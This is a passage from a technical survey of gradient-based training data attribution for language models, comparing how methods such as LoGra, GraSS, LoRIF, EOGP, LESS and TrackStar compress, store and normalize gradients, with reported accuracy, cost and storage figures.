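The noise model also gives a way to decide whether to add more runs, without retraining on test subsets. One can split the independent runs into two equal groups, compute unthresholded scores from each, and find the correlation $r$ between the two sets of scores, averaged over targets. The LDS of all the runs together should then be about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ of what an unlimited number would reach. If $r$ is 0.5, that is 82%, and doubling the number of runs would raise it to 89%. If $r$ is 0.1, that is 43%, and doubling would raise it to 55%. A high correlation means more runs will not help much, but the scores can still be wrong, because errors from linearizing the network affect both groups alike.

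## Recording and storing gradients for large models

Every extra checkpoint in the average requires its own set of projected gradients, and even one set is hard to produce for a large model. The first obstacle is the size of the random matrix. For a model with 300 million parameters and a projection to 1,024 dimensions, the matrix has about 300 billion entries and takes up more than 1 TB at four bytes per entry, far more than a graphics processor (GPU) can hold.

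### Generating the matrix when needed

A computer generates random numbers deterministically from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can recreate the whole matrix. *Uncovering Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2023) uses this to project gradients without storing a matrix. The simplest way is to generate one block of the matrix, multiply, discard the block and go on to the next. This fits in memory, but it is slow because the GPU has to write every random entry to memory and read it back.

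Park and colleagues wrote a GPU routine for TRAK that generates each entry of the projection matrix as it is needed and never stores it. The routine projects separate pieces of the gradient in parallel and adds up the results. It is over 200 times faster than working block by block. The training and target gradients must be projected with the same random seed, because inner products between vectors from two different projections are meaningless.

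The routine still performs $d \times k$ multiplications per example. Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, found that the routine's running time on a V100 GPU grew linearly with $k$. The running time of AFFD and QK, two structured projections Schioppa proposed, did not change with $k$.

Even a fast projection requires forming each example's full gradient, which takes up 32 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters at four bytes per number. Ordinary training avoids this because it needs only the sum of the gradients over a batch.

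### Projecting before the gradient exists

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, found a way to compute the projected gradient without forming the full one. Their method, LoGra, uses the structure of linear layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. Such a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. For token $t$ of a text, let $x_t$ be the layer's input activations and $\delta_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is a sum of outer products, one per token:

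$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, x_t^\top.$$

LoGra works on the two short vectors in each product:

1. During the forward pass, multiply each $x_t$ by a random matrix $P_A$ with $k_A$ rows.
2. During the backward pass, multiply each $\delta_t$ by a random matrix $P_E$ with $k_E$ rows.
3. Take the outer product of the two results for each token and add them up.

The sum is a $k_E \times k_A$ matrix, and it equals the full gradient projected from both sides:

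$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_E\, \delta_t)(P_A\, x_t)^\top = P_E\, (\nabla_W L)\, P_A^\top.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and with $k_A = k_E = 64$, the full gradient has about 16.8 million entries and the projected one has 4,096. A dense projection matrix between them would need about 69 billion entries, whereas $P_A$ and $P_E$ together have about 524,000. For an entire model with 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues estimate that the projection matrices take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a dense one. In general, the memory and computation needed for projection fall from the order of $dk$ to the order of $\sqrt{dk}$.

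LoGra attaches three small layers to each linear layer: $P_A$, a bottleneck filled with zeros, and $P_E^\top$. The zeros leave the model's output unchanged. The gradient of the bottleneck is exactly the projected gradient, so standard automatic differentiation computes it with little extra code.

LoGra restricts the form of the projection, so the projection needs more dimensions for the same theoretical guarantee. It also builds a separate curvature matrix for each layer, so it ignores interactions between layers.

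Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text, using one A100 GPU. They compared it with influence functions based on EK-FAC, the version of K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues. This baseline has to recompute the training gradients for every batch of targets.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second while recording | 1,740, then 419 in a second pass | 4,696 |
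| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Pairs of training and target examples scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |

At these speeds, LoGra takes about 59 hours to record the billion tokens. Scoring them for 256 targets would then take under two hours, compared with the 11,300 GPU hours that Choe and colleagues estimate for EK-FAC. The speed-up of about 6,500 times applies only to scoring and depends on scoring many targets together. With four targets at a time, as in the EK-FAC test, LoGra scored 1,600 pairs per second, about 130 times as fast as EK-FAC.

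The LoGra paper measured accuracy by retraining small models on random halves of the data and computing the linear datamodeling score (LDS). LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above plain inner products on two image datasets and on GPT-2. It also beat TRAK on the image datasets, but each method used only one trained model, and TRAK is weak without averaging over several models. On Llama, the only check was reading the top-ranked texts. Many resembled the model's answer in subject or style, but for Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, many had no visible connection to the answer.

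Choe and colleagues also tried replacing the random matrices with the strongest principal directions of the activations and output gradients. This improved the scores on images but not on GPT-2, so they kept random matrices for the large models.

### Skipping most of the gradient

*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation further by compressing only a random subset of the gradient's entries, called a mask. It can ignore most of the gradient because a single example's gradient often contains many zeros, which arise when activation functions such as ReLU switch off parts of the network, and many of the other entries are redundant. GraSS gives each entry it keeps a random sign and adds it to one randomly chosen position in the output. The amount of computation depends on the number of entries kept, not on the size of the model.

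They tested this with TRAK on CIFAR-2, using a ResNet-9, an A40 GPU and a projection dimension of 8,192:

| Compression | LDS | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's own projector | 0.475 | 81.9 s |
| Sparse projection of the full gradient | 0.475 | 17.5 s |
| GraSS with a random mask | 0.455 | 0.4 s |
| Random mask alone | 0.424 | 0.1 s |

GraSS gives up about 4% of the LDS for a projection that is 200 times faster. (The paper describes TRAK's projector as a fast transform whose cost should hardly depend on $k$. In its own tests the time rose from 32 to 82 seconds between $k = 2{,}048$ and $k = 8{,}192$, which looks more like the dense routine that Schioppa timed.)

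FactGraSS adapts the idea to linear layers so that it also never forms the full gradient. To get 1,024 numbers for a layer, it keeps 64 of the input activations and 64 of the output gradients, forms their $64 \times 64$ outer products, and adds the 4,096 results into 1,024 positions with random signs. On GPT-2 with 4,096 numbers per layer, FactGraSS had an LDS of 0.236 and LoGra had 0.234, but compression took 6 seconds with FactGraSS and 22 with LoGra. Masking alone did equally well at that size (0.239), but with 256 numbers per layer it scored 0.103, compared with 0.113 for FactGraSS and 0.119 for LoGra.

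On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one H200 GPU, FactGraSS compressed about 2.7 times as many tokens per second as LoGra. The headline claim of "up to 165% faster" refers to this compression step. The whole recording stage, which includes running the model and writing to disk, was only about 17% faster. FactGraSS also doesn't reduce storage, since its output is as long as LoGra's for the same $k$. The evidence for accuracy at this scale is weak, because Hu, Melkonian and colleagues picked the most relevant examples by hand from the top ten.

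### Storing two factors instead of a matrix

Longer projections give better scores but need more disk space. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured this for LoGra on GPT-2 with 233,000 training texts. Its LDS was 0.137 with 36 GiB of stored gradients, 0.214 with 144 GiB and 0.312 with 575 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

LoRIF approximates LoGra's $k_E \times k_A$ matrix for each layer by the outer product of two vectors, $u v^\top$. Storing $u$ and $v$ takes $k_E + k_A$ numbers instead of $k_E k_A$, or 64 instead of 1,024 for a $32 \times 32$ matrix. Using more pairs of vectors gives a closer approximation but takes proportionally more space.

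The approximation assumes that the contributions of different tokens point in similar directions, so that one outer product can represent most of their sum. This assumption is poor for GPT-2, where a single pair of vectors captured only 30% to 38% of the matrix's squared size. With the projection held fixed, storing one pair instead of the full matrix lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207.

It also cut storage from 2,298 GiB to 17 GiB, though, and at equal storage a long projection with crude factors did better than a short projection kept in full:

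| Method on GPT-2 | Storage | LDS | Time for 487 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 0.312 | 211 s |
| LoRIF, 32 pairs of vectors | 511 GiB | 0.343 | 287 s |
| LoGra | 144 GiB | 0.214 | 56 s |
| LoRIF, one pair | 17 GiB | 0.207 | 26 s |
| FactGraSS | 17 GiB | 0.097 | not reported |
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 2 GiB | 0.394 | 20 hours |

A long projection makes the curvature matrix unmanageable too. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, cutting each side to a quarter gives $k = 147{,}456$, and a $k \times k$ matrix of that size takes over 80 GB. LoRIF keeps only the $r$ strongest directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$ of the training gradients, with eigenvalues $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_r$, and treats the curvature everywhere else as equal to the ridge term. The influence of training gradient $g$ on target gradient $g'$ then becomes, up to sign,

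$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \Big( g^\top g' - \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda}\, (v_j^\top g)(v_j^\top g') \Big).$$

This is a plain inner product minus most of the agreement along the strongest directions, where the curvature is greatest.

Li and colleagues' largest experiment used Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining was infeasible, so they trained the model for one step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the target text rose. It rose by 0.18 percentage points with the examples selected using LoGra and by 0.39 with those selected using LoRIF. LoRIF needed 1,335 GiB of storage, compared with 1,815 GiB for LoGra. On GPT-2, this measure had closely tracked the LDS for gradient-based methods, which gives it some credibility, but it tests the effect of adding a few top examples, not of removing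 data.

Building the LoRIF store took about 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, compared with 180 for LoGra. LoRIF processes each batch of 1,000 targets about four minutes faster, so it recovers the extra 20 hours after roughly 295 batches. For Apertus, accuracy is a better reason than speed to choose LoRIF.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used a simpler version to look for fine-tuning examples that weaken a language model's safety training. They kept the 64 numbers per layer, dropped the curvature correction and computed gradients only for the last four transformer blocks. In their tests, using two blocks gave noticeably worse results, and using six or eight gave hardly any improvement. Eight H100 GPUs processed 939,343 examples in about an hour. Removing the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe responses before fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a standard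 jailbreak attack by up to 22%. This is good evidence that the simpler scores can be used to choose which data to remove. Reddy and colleagues do not use the scores to predict how much an output would change, and there is little reason to expect the scores to work for that without the curvature correction.

### One bit per coordinate

Storing each number less precisely also saves space. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, September 2026) introduces EOGP, which prepares the gradients in two stages and then keeps only the sign of each coordinate.

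Influence normally has an inverse curvature matrix between two gradients. EOGP applies the square root of that inverse to each gradient instead, which gives the same score as a plain inner product:

$$g^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g' = \big\langle (G + \lambda I)^{-1/2} g,\; (G + \lambda I)^{-1/2} g' \big\rangle.$$

Heo and colleagues prove that, among linear compressions to $k$ numbers, keeping the top $k$ principal components of these rescaled training gradients minimizes the worst-case error over future targets of limited size. The full calculation is too large for a language model, so EOGP uses EK-FAC to preselect 262,144 directions in each layer, then finds the principal components among those from a sample of 10,000 conversations.

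For each layer, it then stores the signs of the $k$ coordinates and one scale, the coordinates' average absolute value. If the coordinates are 0.9, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.5, the signs are +, −, + and −, and the scale is 0.5. For a target with coordinates 1, 0, 2 and −1, the exact inner product is 1.8, and the stored version gives $0.5 \times (1 - 0 + 2 + 1) = 2.0$. The target's coordinates stay at full precision. With thousands of coordinates, many of the rounding errors cancel.

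Storing only the sign of each coordinate works for some kinds of compressed gradient but not others. At 96 KB per example on GPT-2, EOGP's one-bit scores had a correlation of 0.92 with its 16-bit scores. For LoGra, the correlation was 0.09 with random matrices and −0.36 with principal directions. This is probably because LoGra's coordinates differ greatly in size. Storing only signs makes the small coordinates as large as the rest, and the inverse curvature matrix then magnifies them. EOGP evens out the coordinates' sizes before taking signs.

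Heo and colleagues computed the LDS using published losses from GPT-2 models trained on random halves of WikiText-2. EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF had with 1,536 KB. An uncompressed gradient would take 162 MB.

For OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the methods' rankings could only be compared with those from uncompressed EK-FAC, using 1,000 candidate examples and 100 targets. At equal storage, EOGP agreed with EK-FAC much better than the other methods did. This comparison could favour EOGP, which uses EK-FAC's curvature. However, EOGP still agreed better on the 7-billion-parameter model when LoGra and GraSS used the same curvature, and on GPT-2 closer agreement with EK-FAC generally went with a higher LDS.

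EOGP also needs large matrices that all the examples share. For the 32-billion-parameter model with 2,048 coordinates per layer, each example takes 115.6 KB, but the matrices for the principal components take 481 GB. With fewer than about 4 million examples, the shared matrices take more space than the per-example data. A variant, EOGP-R, avoids these matrices by using a structured random projection for the second stage. Building the store took 0.25 seconds per example on a B200 GPU, slightly less than LoGra took, so a million examples would take nearly three days.

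### A storage budget

Take a million documents and a model with 200 linear layers. At 1,024 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, the store takes

$$10^6 \times 200 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 410 \text{ GB}.$$

At 64 numbers per layer, it takes about 26 GB. The same arithmetic for each method, with typical settings, gives:

| Method | Stored per document | Total | Largest model its developers tested | GPU |
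|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 4,096 numbers for the whole model | 8 GB | mT5-small, 300 million parameters | A100 |
| LoGra | 4,096 numbers per layer | 1.6 TB | Llama 3, 8 billion | A100 |
| FactGraSS | 1,024 numbers per layer | 410 GB | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | H200 |
| LoRIF | 64 numbers per layer | 26 GB | Apertus, 70 billion | H200 |
| EOGP | 2,048 bits and one scale per layer | 52 GB, plus about 215 GB shared | OLMo 2, 32 billion | B200 |

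TRAK has the smallest store because it projects the whole gradient to a single vector, but it needs a separate store for each model it averages over. Twenty models would take about 160 GB. The later methods generally use one final checkpoint, since few people can train a large language model several times, and use the space for a longer projection. Using several checkpoints multiplies the totals by the number of checkpoints.

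Document length affects the recording time but not the size of the store, because each method adds up the tokens' gradients before saving the result. Li and colleagues cut each example to 512 or 1,024 tokens, so anything later in a document did not affect its score.

### From a target to its scores

Once the store exists, answering a new question takes one pass through it:

1. Run the model on the target text and compute the gradient of the chosen output, with the same layers and projection matrices as for the training data.
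2. Multiply the target's projected gradient in each layer by that layer's inverse curvature matrix. This happens once per target, however many training documents there are.
3. Read the stored gradients from disk in batches. For each document, take the inner product with the target's vector in every layer and add up the layers.
4. Keep the highest and lowest scores, or all of them if the question concerns a whole data source.

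For LoRIF, the inner product in step 3 does not require rebuilding the matrices, because

$$\langle u v^\top,\, u' v'^\top \rangle = (u^\top u')(v^\top v').$$

With 32 numbers in each vector, this takes 65 multiplications instead of 1,024. The curvature correction adds some work for each document.

Reading gradients from disk is usually the slowest part of scoring. When Li and colleagues scored 1,000 targets against 233,000 documents, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of which went to loading gradients. Storing gradients as single pairs of vectors cut the total to 11 seconds, and also approximating the curvature cut it to 7. In the budget above, a disk that reads 5 GB per second would need 82 seconds for the 410 GB store and about 5 for the 26 GB one. Every target needs the same data, so it makes sense to collect targets and score them together. Choe and colleagues also load the next batch while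 the GPU scores the current one.

GraSS multiplies the training gradients by the inverse matrix from step 2 during the recording stage, before storing them. Each query then becomes a search for the largest inner products, which existing vector databases do quickly. However, changing the ridge term later requires rewriting all the stored gradients, which isn't necessary if the target gradient is multiplied by the matrix instead.

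### Encoders that imitate gradient rankings

All of these methods still run the large model forwards and backwards on every training document. An encoder, a small network that turns a text into a vector, can avoid most of that work if it learns to predict which documents would score highly. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) describes two such encoders. AirRep, from 2025, learns from the losses measured in thousands of small training runs and combines the vectors of several documents to capture their joint effect. Influcoder, the paper's own method, learns from the gradients of one trained model and scores each document separately.

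To train Influcoder, Kachler and colleagues compute the large model's gradients with respect to small LoRA adapters for a sample of documents and targets, then take the cosine similarity of every pair. The encoder learns to produce vectors whose cosine similarities follow the same ranking. Once trained, it can score a new document in one pass, without computing gradients.

With Qwen3-4B as the large model, an encoder with 68 million parameters was 35 times faster than LoGra, and 18 times faster than LoGra using a 1.7-billion-parameter model in place of Qwen3-4B. Including training time, the encoder took less total time than LoGra with the smaller model after about 25,000 documents. The smallest encoder stores 512 numbers per document, so a million documents take about 1 GB at two bytes per number, whatever the size of the language model.

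Kachler and colleagues also tested Influcoder on finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Its average precision was 0.646, close to the 0.659 of LESS, which compares LoRA gradients directly. Influcoder took about six minutes, including training, while LESS took 80. On a second version of the test, the gap in precision was wider, with 0.714 for Influcoder and 0.758 for LESS. When the task was to find the training texts that express a given fact, Influcoder ranked 46% of them in its top 50, compared with 50% for LESS.

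The encoder can only be as good as the scores it imitates. Influcoder's scores are computed without an inverse curvature matrix, so they don't reflect that fifty near-copies of a document make each copy dispensable. An encoder trained on one checkpoint also reflects that checkpoint, because its input is only the text and not the model. Its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text missing from its training sample, so Kachler and colleagues recommend LESS or LoGra for data from arbitrary sources.

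## Adapting the method to language models

TRAK can fail almost completely on a language model's training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* tested it with a model of 8 billion parameters. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with about 300 distractor sentences per fact, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million candidate sentences. The drop came largely from applying the factor $1-p$ to whole texts, the error described earlier, and from not normalizing the gradients, whose lengths vary widely.

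### What is different about training a language model

Hardly anyone can pretrain a large language model twenty times, so the scores come from one run and contain noise that averaging over several runs would reduce.

Pretraining also stops well short of a minimum of the loss. The 8-billion-parameter model made two passes through its data and finished with a loss of 1.77 per token on held-out text, which means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 17%. Stopping short of a minimum weakens both the leave-one-out formula and the linear model's estimate of the curvature.

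One option is to estimate only how a single training step on a document changes the target, as TracIn does. This does not require the model to be at a minimum of the training loss.

The remaining issues are the optimizer, which is usually Adam or a related method rather than plain gradient descent, and gradient lengths, which vary widely between documents.

### Correcting for the optimizer

Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately. With learning rate $\eta$, a step on training example $z_i$ is

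$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \Gamma(z_i), \qquad \Gamma(z_i) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradients, including the latest one, $v$ is a running average of their squares (the second-moment estimate), and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are typically around 10 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are around 0.1.

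To first order, the step changes the target's loss by

$$L(z, \theta_{t+1}) - L(z, \theta_t) \;\approx\; -\eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)^\top\, \Gamma(z_i).$$

The optimizer transforms only the training example's gradient. The target's gradient converts the resulting step into a change in loss, so it needs no correction for the optimizer. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses this asymmetric product to select fine-tuning data.

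TrackStar divides both gradients by the root of the second-moment estimate, which it takes from Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Ignoring momentum (the averaging in $m$) and writing $V$ for the diagonal matrix of second moments, the two methods compute

$$\nabla L(z)^\top V^{-1/2}\, \nabla L(z_i) \quad \text{(LESS)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla L(z)^\top V^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i) \quad \text{(TrackStar)}.$$

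Suppose a model has two parameters with typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, and the training and target gradients are both $(10, 0.1)$. Their plain inner product is 100.01, nearly all of it from the first parameter. Correcting only the training gradient gives $(1, 1)$ and a product of 10.1, and 99% of it still comes from the first parameter. Correcting both gradients gives a product of 2, half from each parameter.

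LESS's version describes the next training step correctly, because the target's loss is more sensitive to the first parameter. TrackStar's version is an influence function that uses only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher as its curvature matrix. It accounts for how strongly the other training data constrain each parameter, which matters more for a document's long-run effect than for the next training step. Neither study's ablations test the other's version.

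The correction has to come before the random projection, because the projection mixes the parameters together. It also requires the optimizer's running averages, which are often not published with the model. Xia and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model briefly and use the averages from that run.

At Adam's usual setting, the momentum term $m$ gives the example's own gradient a weight of 0.1 and the earlier gradients a weight of 0.9. The earlier gradients are the same for every candidate, so examples with very small gradients all get almost the same $\Gamma$, whatever their content.

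To measure how much the correction helps, Xia and colleagues selected 5% of a fine-tuning dataset with each version of the score, trained Llama-2-7B on each selection and tested it on three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TydiQA of questions about passages in several languages, and BBH of difficult reasoning tasks. The sign version uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as in the kernel that Malladi and colleagues derived for early training with Adam.

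| Training gradient | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Plain | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Sign only | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Adam | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

The full correction improves on plain gradients by 0.8 points on average, but gives no improvement on TydiQA. In the main experiments, results on a single benchmark varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points between random seeds, so the average gain is not much larger than this variation.

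Kachler and colleagues also found mixed results with Pythia-1B. LESS was better than plain gradient similarity at finding toxic examples, with average precision 0.03 and 0.07 higher on two datasets, but it took more than three times as long. When tracing facts, the two methods retrieved about the same share of relevant texts, and plain gradient similarity tended to rank the first relevant text higher.

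### Giving every gradient the same length

The length of a text's gradient depends partly on whether one sums or averages over its tokens. If a text has $T$ tokens whose gradients are independent and each have length $s$, their sum has a length of about $s\sqrt{T}$ and their average about $s/\sqrt{T}$. Going from 16 tokens to 1,600 makes the summed gradient ten times longer and the averaged one ten times shorter. TrackStar sums over tokens, so long documents would dominate its rankings without a correction. LESS averages over the tokens of the answer, which favours short answers.

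Both methods solve this by scaling every gradient to length one, which turns the inner product into cosine similarity. Summing and averaging then give the same result. For a single target and checkpoint, only the scaling of the training gradients affects the ranking.

In LESS, normalization made far more difference than the optimizer correction. The numbers in brackets are the average lengths of the selected answers in tokens:

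| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 (105) | 52.7 (105) | 38.9 (105) |
| Inner product | 47.3 (11) | 52.3 (20) | 37.4 (19) |
| Cosine | 50.2 (15) | 56.2 (44) | 41.5 (101) |

Data selected with inner products performed worse than random data on two of the three benchmarks. Even with normalization, the answers selected for MMLU were about a seventh as long as those in the pool. MMLU's own answers are single letters, so short answers may have more in common with them.

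Two documents show how normalization can reverse a ranking. Let the target's gradient be $(1, 0)$:

| | Long web page | Short paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (6, 8) | (4, 3) |
| Length of gradient | 10 | 5 |
| Inner product with target | 6 | 4 |
| Cosine with target | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The web page ranks first by inner product and the paragraph by cosine. Under plain gradient descent, a step on the web page would help the target more, a difference that the cosine leaves out. But that step would also change the model much more in ways unrelated to the target. The cosine measures how much a document helps for a given amount of movement in the parameters, which is often more useful for selecting training data.

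Normalization also works against the leverage correction. Suppose that a curvature matrix $R$ adjusts the projected gradients first. The cosine is then

$$\frac{\phi(z)^\top R^{-1} \phi_i}{\sqrt{\phi(z)^\top R^{-1} \phi(z)}\; \sqrt{\phi_i^\top R^{-1} \phi_i}}.$$

The second square root in the denominator contains the training example's influence on itself, which is essentially its leverage. Normalization therefore lowers the scores that the leverage correction would raise, so the unnormalized scores are also worth keeping for predicting how large an effect removing training data will have.

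### LESS: selecting data for a skill

LESS starts from a few examples of a skill and looks for fine-tuning data that would improve it. Xia and colleagues' main experiment had about 270,000 candidates and went as follows:

1. Fine-tune Llama-2-7B with LoRA adapters on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs, saving a checkpoint and the optimizer's averages after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's Adam-corrected gradient for the 135 million adapter parameters and project it to length 8,192.
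3. For each subtask, such as one MMLU subject, average the plain gradients of the few available examples.
4. Add up the cosines between the two over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate, and keep each candidate's highest score on any subtask.
5. Train the final model on the top 5%.

Like TracIn, LESS uses no curvature matrix, so it does not discount duplicates. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and storing them took 17.7 GB.

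Across three models and three benchmarks, the selected 5% gave better results than the full dataset in five of nine cases. On Llama-2-7B, it also beat BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, by 1.7 to 3.5 points.

The brief fine-tuning in step 1 was essential. Using gradients from the original pretrained model gave an average score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for the full method. That version also lacked the optimizer correction, but the correction adds too little to explain the gap. Using one checkpoint instead of four gave 47.8. Both results suggest that the gradients change considerably at the start of fine-tuning.

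### TrackStar: searching a pretraining corpus

TrackStar covers a model's entire pretraining data. The TrackStar study trained its largest model on the English part of C4, a web corpus with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and scored every passage using the final checkpoint. The score is the cosine between two vectors of the form

$$R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

one for the target and one for the training passage. $P$ is the same kind of two-sided projection as in LoGra. It yields 4,096 numbers for each of 16 groups of layers, or 65,536 in total, and the stored vectors for C4 take up 87 TB.

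The curvature matrix $R$ differs from TRAK's. The targets in the experiment were sentences to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Questions about the same relation share a template, so a matrix built from the training data alone left many of the same template-like passages at the top for different facts. TrackStar therefore mixes in a matrix built from the targets' gradients:

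$$R = \alpha\, R_{\text{target}} + (1 - \alpha)\, R_{\text{train}}.$$

If the template's direction has an eigenvalue of 100 in $R_{\text{target}}$ and 1 in $R_{\text{train}}$, its eigenvalue in the mixture at $\alpha = 0.9$ is 90.1. Agreement in that direction then counts about a ninetieth as much as it would with $R_{\text{train}}$ alone. The study set $\alpha$ to 0.90 for Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4 to reduce the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest directions in the targets. As a side effect, the scores for one question depend on which other questions are in the set.

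An ablation shows how much each correction contributes. Each version of the method ranked the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts. Mean reciprocal rank measures how highly it ranked sentences that state the fact. The last column reports a one-step test like the one Li and colleagues used for LoRIF, run on one retrieved sentence at a time and averaged over the top ten.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
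|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| Unit length | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Unit length, optimizer correction | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| Unit length, ordinary curvature matrix | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar (all three, mixed matrix) | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 |

Scaling gradients to unit length improves both measures the most. The optimizer correction and the curvature matrix partly substitute for each other because both rely on the average squares of gradients. The mixed matrix mainly helps find sentences that state the fact, and it hardly changes how much the retrieved text affects the model.

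On C4 itself, plain inner products were nearly useless even with the optimizer correction, because long, irrelevant passages ranked highest. The average rise in probability was 0.04 points. Scaling the gradients to unit length increased the average rise to 1.95 points, and using the mixed matrix increased it to 2.11.

Normalization helps surprisingly much, given that the test rewards large effects. The study concludes that gradients with large norms mostly added noise. The test may also favour cosines because Adafactor normally caps the size of each update, so steps on different documents are more similar in size.

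Correcting for curvature can also make results worse. In Kachler and colleagues' toxicity tests, DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian for LoRA adapters, had average precisions of 0.152 and 0.176, compared with 0.631 and 0.689 for plain gradient similarity and just under 0.3 for BM25.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact, but training on those texts changes the model's answer less. On C4, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687, compared with 0.338 for TrackStar, but its texts raised the probability of the answer by 0.83 points, compared with 2.11 for TrackStar's. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the texts TrackStar retrieved.

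Many of TrackStar's top passages could help the model make a good guess. When the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When the model was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage described a different man called Alemayehu. Such passages may teach the model which names and places tend to go together. Overall, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

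Some results were noise. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded came from a podcast about comics and video games. Other passages repeated the answer many times without saying anything relevant, and summing over tokens can give these repetitions a high score.

The one-step test can understate the influence of passages that state facts the model learned early in training. The model already predicts the statement of such a fact well, so the statement has a small gradient and another step on it changes little, even though the passage may have originally taught the model the fact. The test also gives TrackStar an advantage over BM25, because TrackStar's scores come from gradients at the same checkpoint where the test takes its step.

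The gap narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, because more of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. For facts mentioned between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, almost 40% of the top ten passages did so. The share fell for the most common facts, possibly because the model had learned them so early.

### Does the gradient reflect content or format?

Xia and colleagues argue that LESS finds examples that require the same kind of reasoning as the target. For a question about a Bengali passage, BM25 selected a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, while LESS selected an English question about a passage. However, the English example resembled the target in format as well as in reasoning.

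*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separated task from format by rewriting the questions from five benchmarks in each of seven answer formats. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, reading, mathematics, science and computer code. The formats were of three kinds: yes-or-no judgments, four-option multiple choice, and JSON, a structured data format. This produced 35 datasets, so any two could share a task, a format, both or neither.

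The experiment used 64 examples from each dataset and averaged the cosines between the gradients of every pair. Since noisy gradients lower this average, it then divided by the datasets' internal agreement:

$$\tilde c(A, B) = \frac{\hat c(A, B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}.$$

Here $\hat c(A, B)$ is the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within each. The corrected cosine was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same format class and about 0 for the same task in different classes. This pattern held for models from several families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at every training stage tested.

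This is strong evidence against treating a high cosine as a sign of a shared skill. It is weaker evidence about whether gradients can identify a particular fact, because two general-knowledge questions usually concern unrelated facts, and at most one in 64 of the compared pairs could involve the same question. The experiment also used plain gradients, whereas TrackStar uses a mixed matrix to reduce the weight of shared templates.

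The paper then examined the data that LESS had selected. Compared with the whole pool, the MMLU selection had 3.7 times the share of multiple-choice answers, the BBH selection 2.4 times the share of step-by-step reasoning, and the TydiQA selection 1.9 times the share of short answers. The first two increases were small in absolute terms. Multiple-choice answers, for example, rose from 0.9% of the pool to about 3% of the MMLU selection. Short answers rose from a quarter of the pool to nearly half of the TydiQA selection.

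Preferring the target's format can be reasonable because, as *Form Over Content* acknowledges, training on matching formats often improves benchmark scores. But someone who uses multiple-choice questions to select training data for a medical chatbot may get more multiple-choice questions rather than more medical content.

### Removing the evidence and retraining

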